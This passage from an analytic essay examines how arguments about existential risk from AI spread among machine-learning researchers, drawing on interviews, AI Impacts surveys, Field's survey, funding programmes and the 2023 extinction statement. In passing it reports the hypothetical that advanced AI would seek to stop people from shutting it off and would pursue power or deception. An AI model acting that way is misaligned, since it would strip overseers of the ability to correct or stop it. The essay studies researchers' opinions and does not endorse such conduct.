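A bigger problem is that people may have liked Steinhardt's posts because they contain little to object to. The posts make no explicit claim about existential risk and barely mention alignment. One commenter pointed out that an article on an unrelated subject could have won. Another guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt and change nothing, but would come away from Gates's talk knowing that alignment was a real field. Gates and Burns didn't ask whether any of the pieces had changed people's minds, so their data can't settle this.

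Milder writing might attract more readers, but to less relevant work. One commenter defended the mild approach, suggesting that a person who starts thinking about how models change as they grow might be more open to the harder arguments a year later. Another was alarmed at the idea of choosing arguments for their appeal, because false ideas can be appealing too.

Gates and Burns did not test ARCHES or *X-Risk Analysis*, both of which are much longer than any of the eight they did test. Judging by their results, researchers new to the subject would probably have preferred *X-Risk Analysis* to ARCHES because it has more about experiments, though its title would have made it less appealing.

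### What 97 interviews changed

Gates had already tried to persuade researchers in person, interviewing 97 of them in February and March 2022. Of these, 92 had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML the year before. Gates asked what they thought of two arguments. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off.

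Opinion was divided on both arguments. People who rejected the first often said that ordinary AI development would solve the problem, that testing would catch it, or that humans have alignment problems too. Those who rejected the second mostly thought that developers wouldn't build a system with such incentives, or that someone would be watching it.

Only 41% had heard of AI alignment, though 76% had heard of AI safety. Of the 55 who discussed whether they might work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested, and almost all of them said they would first need to learn more, or to have a specific research question or some incentive. *X-Risk Analysis* came out a few months later with a list of problems and advice on choosing between them, which was roughly what they were asking for. Some of those who weren't interested wanted examples of the danger in existing systems. Researchers had few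 such examples in early 2022 and have many more now.

Five or six months after the interviews, 51% of the participants said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% (about 14 people) said it had led them to do something new at work. These answers are better evidence than the ratings because they concern what people did later. They also predate ChatGPT, so its release can't have influenced them.

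But these results are self-reported, and participants were reporting to the person who had interviewed them. A "lasting effect" could be a change of career or a slightly better memory of an argument. There was no comparison group, and AI progressed rapidly in 2022 even before November, so some participants might have changed their minds anyway. Gates also tended not to ask about working on alignment when someone had rejected the arguments, which makes the 13 out of 55 look more encouraging than it should. The same arguments would probably have less effect in print, because a paper can't answer a reader's particular objection the way a conversation can.

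### Four surveys of conference authors

The longest record of researchers' opinions comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences four times. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that her team writes to every author whose address it can find, tells them only that the survey is about the future of AI progress, and pays them to respond. Most of the questions have barely changed between surveys.

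| Survey | Authors invited from | Responses used | Response rate | Want more safety research | Median chance of an extinction-level outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 conferences | 352 | 21% | 49% | 5% |
| 2022 | 2 conferences | 738 | 17% | 69% | 5% |
| 2023 | 6 venues | 2,778 | 15% | 70% | 5% |
| December 2024 | 6 venues | 1,580 | 10% | 72% | 10% |

AI Impacts didn't publish the last of these surveys until September 2026. Its results are already out of date in one sense, because the researchers answered long before the Hugging Face attack and most of the other incidents described above.

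The share of researchers who want more safety research rose by 20 percentage points between 2016 and 2022 and has hardly moved since. A survey by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues helps date the rise. Their paper, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, appeared at the IJCAI conference in 2022, but they surveyed researchers in September and October 2019. Of the 524 who responded, 68% thought the field should prioritize AI safety more.

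Zhang and colleagues ran their survey seven months before ARCHES came out. If the two surveys' figures are comparable, nearly all of the rise in support happened before either of the two central papers existed. But the surveys defined the research differently. AI Impacts asked about research aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than at improving capabilities. Zhang and colleagues asked about making AI more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what its operator intends, which are also goals of ordinary product development. Their wording may have won more support, in which case some of the rise came between 2019 and 2022. Even then, the rise had happened by the summer of 2022, too early for ChatGPT to have caused it and only just after *X-Risk Analysis* came out.

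The surveys also don't follow the same people. Machine learning grew enormously over these years, so the results may have shifted because newcomers already held different views, even if nobody changed their mind.

Zhang and colleagues also found that 59% of researchers wanted institutions to review a paper's ethical implications before publication. NeurIPS introduced its short-lived impact statements the following year, but researchers could support such a rule in a survey without being willing to do the extra work of writing a statement.

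### How likely researchers think extinction is

The figures in the last column of the table come from differently worded questions. In 2016 AI Impacts asked people to divide 100% between possible long-run results of very advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, and gave human extinction as an example of extremely bad. The other three figures come from direct questions added in later surveys. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 2023 version asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". An answer of 5% therefore doesn't mean a 5% chance of human extinction.

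Opinion moved much less between 2023 and 2024 than the doubling of the median suggests. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Most people answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% once half of them say 10% or more. In 2023, between 38% and 51% did so, depending on the wording. In the latest survey, 51% did with the three versions of the question combined, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results.

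Researchers' expectations about timing changed more. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 the typical researcher gave it an even chance of arriving by 2061, and by the end of 2024 that date had moved up to 2042. The biggest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT was released. Over the same period, the median estimate of the chance of extinction stayed at 5% and support for safety research rose by one point. Researchers seem to have concluded from ChatGPT that powerful AI was coming sooner, but not, at first, that it was more dangerous.

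Many people distrust these surveys. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey and would have given different answers. Self-selection can have a large effect. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question beforehand, the mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the figure for AI researchers.

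AI Impacts has a good reply to this. In 2023 the median was still 5% among people who said they had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and who are therefore unlikely to have taken part to raise the alarm. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit in protest at the questions about extinction. But response rates have kept falling since 2016, and the argument would need to be repeated with the latest data.

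But if people who have barely considered the subject give the same answer as everyone else, the number may partly reflect how people respond to any question about a remote disaster. Grace presents the forecasts only as rough estimates that refute the idea that nobody in AI is worried, and they are good enough for that.

The surveys don't show that extinction is researchers' main worry. In the latest one, according to Portfolio, 83% thought AI's role in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI system with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. That study had a response rate of 4%, but its result is compatible with the others, since someone can think a disaster 5% likely and still spend more time worrying about things that are already happening.

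Researchers also disagree about how fast AI should progress. When asked what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which 272 AI experts gave estimates over several rounds. They judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results by 2030 if the world carried on as it was. But a financial loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than that. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, nearly 40% wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems, and almost half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

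### Concern without much familiarity

Many researchers agree that the subject matters but know little about it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people, mostly academics. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought people generally overstated those risks. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements, which are compatible because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

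Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas. This table shows the share who had never heard of each idea or had only heard of it.

| Idea | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 70% |
| Markov random fields (a standard statistical model) | 41% | 44% |

According to the paper's abstract, only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence. This can't be right if 37% knew at least a little about it. The 21% may be the share who chose "heard of it" from a list of five answers.

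The respondents who were least worried also knew least about these ideas, and Field concludes that better explanations of the basics would help. They might, but people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it, so their lack of worry could easily explain their lack of knowledge. His sample also makes the link look stronger, because most of the safety researchers in it came from a single fellowship programme on AI risk and were naturally both worried and well informed.

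Only about 10% of the people Field contacted took part, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Still, both Carlsmith and Ngo et al. base their case for power-seeking AI on instrumental convergence. If well over half of academics in 2025 knew almost nothing about it, the arguments of 2022 had not reached most of their intended audience, at least not in that form.

### Workshops, courses and a government programme

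People who already agree that a problem matters may still need training, money and somewhere to publish, and Hendrycks put a lot of effort into providing these. He and two of his co-authors on the 2021 paper, Steinhardt and Carlini, helped organise the ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS in December 2022, which offered prizes for explaining a paper's relevance to existential risk. His Center for AI Safety also released an online course, *Intro to ML Safety*, and paid a group of students to take it in the summer of 2022. The course follows the same plan as his papers, with lectures on hazard analysis followed by the papers' four areas of safety research. Because students learned the subject in Hendrycks's terms, the course is one of the most direct ways the 2022 ideas could have spread, though people who sign up for a course on safety are usually interested already.

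The big conferences also introduced tracks and subject categories that covered safety. AAAI, another leading AI conference, ran a special track on safe and robust AI in 2023 and one on alignment in 2025. By 2024, researchers submitting to NeurIPS could choose safety in machine learning as a paper's main subject, and the ICLR list for 2025 put alignment and safety in one category with fairness and privacy. Organisers use the categories to find reviewers, so a paper on deception in language models now has a better chance of reaching somebody who knows the earlier work. The categories are broad, though, and most papers in them have nothing to do with extinction.

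In 2023 the US National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic research, opened a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, and that October it announced $10.9 million in grants. The call for proposals excluded research that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better performance on standard measures, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. This exclusion is very close to what *X-Risk Analysis* had recommended a year earlier.

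The similarity doesn't prove that the foundation took the rule from Hendrycks and Mazeika. AI Impacts had already made the same distinction between safety and capabilities in its 2016 survey. The rule has since become common. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, for example, covers only research on making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". More than 100 people from 13 countries gave their views on it at a meeting in May.

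Safety was still a small part of AI research in 2023. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University counted about 30,000 articles on AI safety between 2017 and 2022, or roughly 2% of all AI research. The yearly number quadrupled over that time, but the rest of AI research also grew quickly. In an updated count that ran to 2023, the share was still about 2%. The observatory uses a broad definition that includes much ordinary work on reliability, so the share that deals with existential risk must be smaller. Nearly all of these articles came out before ChatGPT or within a year of it, so the counts show little about what researchers have done since.

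### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in deep learning, signed it, as did Krueger. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* lists leaders of the main AI companies among the signatories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind.

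Less than two years after *Unsolved Problems* omitted extinction, more than a hundred professors signed a one-sentence statement that used the word. The statement gave no reasons and asked nothing of researchers in particular, so people who disagreed about nearly everything else could easily sign it. We can't tell from their signatures which arguments they accepted, if any.

The statement also had little visible effect on the wider field. AI Impacts ran its 2023 survey a few months later and got the same median of 5% as the year before. The statement probably did more to change what researchers felt able to say in public than what they believed, although nobody has measured that directly.

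Signing committed the companies to very little. The Future of Life Institute's index of AI companies includes a grade for "existential safety", which covers whether a company has a credible plan for keeping control of AI as capable as people. In both of its 2025 editions, no company scored higher than a D. The institute campaigns on this risk and chose the panel that gave the grades, so the grading was probably strict, but it was reasonable to judge companies on this when their leaders had called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. ARCHES had used the phrase "existential safety" for its subject, but by 2025 the phrase was common enough that the institute may have taken it from elsewhere.

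### Whether money did the persuading

Some critics think the subject became respectable because rich donors paid for it. Many of those donors belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money and has increasingly focused on AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how AI Impacts frames its survey questions, and reports the complaint that this focus draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and workers' rights.

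Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues give the most detailed version of the criticism in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They describe a community that sustains itself through web forums, careers advice, forecasting, prize competitions and its own research. Its members move into companies, universities and policy organisations, where they continue to influence the debate. In their account, people who share certain moral convictions have built the institutions that certify those convictions as knowledge.

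Much of the description by Ahmed and colleagues is accurate. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety about $5 million in 2022 and was a partner in the National Science Foundation programme, so philanthropists helped pay for what looked like a purely public decision about which research to support. Open Philanthropy is also named among the funders of the 2019 survey. The forums, the prizes and the course fit the description too.

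AI Impacts denies slanting its surveys to please donors. It says money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so it doesn't need to please anyone. That is a fair answer to an accusation of dishonesty, but the critics object to the easy funding itself, since a team that wanted to survey researchers about workers' rights might have had a much harder time finding money. Even if every answer is honest, donors can influence a field by choosing which questions to fund.

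The source of the money doesn't show that the arguments are wrong. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that gave AI its name, and people don't generally doubt the results for that reason. The donors also gave their money after arguments had persuaded them, so the effects of the money and the arguments are hard to separate. The researchers Gates interviewed had said they would need incentives and specific questions, and paying for those helps people act on an interest they already have.

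A stronger reply would be evidence that people became concerned in places the money hadn't reached, and there is a little. Donors had concentrated on Britain and the United States, but in a 2023 survey, researchers who had done their first degree in Asia gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment than others did. They were also less likely to respond, so a representative sample might have been slightly more worried. However, many of them may have moved to American or British universities after their first degree and picked up their views there.

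The critics' strongest argument is about priorities within safety. Donors who care most about extinction have reason to fund work on deception and power-seeking before work on biased hiring software. The survey results suggest that AI researchers would have divided the money differently.

### Separating the papers from ChatGPT

Even without the donors, it would be hard to separate the papers' effect from ChatGPT's. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) recalls a 2017 meeting at Asilomar, California, where the academics were wary of speculation because earlier generations of AI researchers had damaged the field's reputation by promising too much. He writes that academics are still somewhat more cautious than others, but AI can already do so much that they have little need to speculate. This is one computer scientist's recollection, and people who attend such meetings aren't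 typical. But it matches Bengio's own account, in which he had known the arguments for years before ChatGPT made him take them seriously.

His case also shows why it can be misleading to ask whether arguments or events changed people's minds. A researcher who had read about deception and power-seeking would have had a reason to find ChatGPT worrying, while one who had never met the arguments might have seen only a useful product. If that is how it worked, neither the papers nor ChatGPT would have been enough alone, and there is no correct way to divide the credit between them.

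ARCHES had been out for exactly 30 months when ChatGPT appeared, so any effect it had on its own should have begun to show by then in citations, new projects or people changing subject. *X-Risk Analysis* had been out for less than six months, which makes its effect much harder to separate from ChatGPT's. A researcher who read it in June 2022 and started a new project at once would barely have had results by November, so almost all the work it could have inspired came out after ChatGPT.

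To judge the later paper's influence, it is more useful to look for things that ChatGPT wouldn't have produced by itself. A popular chatbot gives people plenty of reasons to study safety, but no particular reason to exclude safety research that works by making models more capable. The National Science Foundation excluded such research within a year of *X-Risk Analysis*. Somebody must have argued for the rule, and the people who drafted the call for proposals could say where they got it. The x-risk sheets and the course are also evidence of this kind, but the size of the field isn't, because we would expect growth whether the paper or ChatGPT was responsible.

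One could also compare research on problems from the 2022 list with research on similar problems that were not on it, and see which grew faster afterwards. The comparison would have to allow for commercial value, since companies had their own reasons to study some listed problems, such as adversarial robustness. Power aversion is a better test because nobody was going to pay for it, and few people took it up.

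The best evidence would come from an experiment. In his survey, Field gave people one of four texts at random and asked about their beliefs before and after. One was the essay by Russell that Gates and Burns had used, and another was a news article that didn't mention existential risk, for comparison. A researcher could do the same with *X-Risk Analysis*, using doctoral students who had not yet chosen a subject, and check two years later what they were working on. This would measure the paper's effect only on people who have grown up with chatbots, since it is too late to test it on a field that had never seen one.
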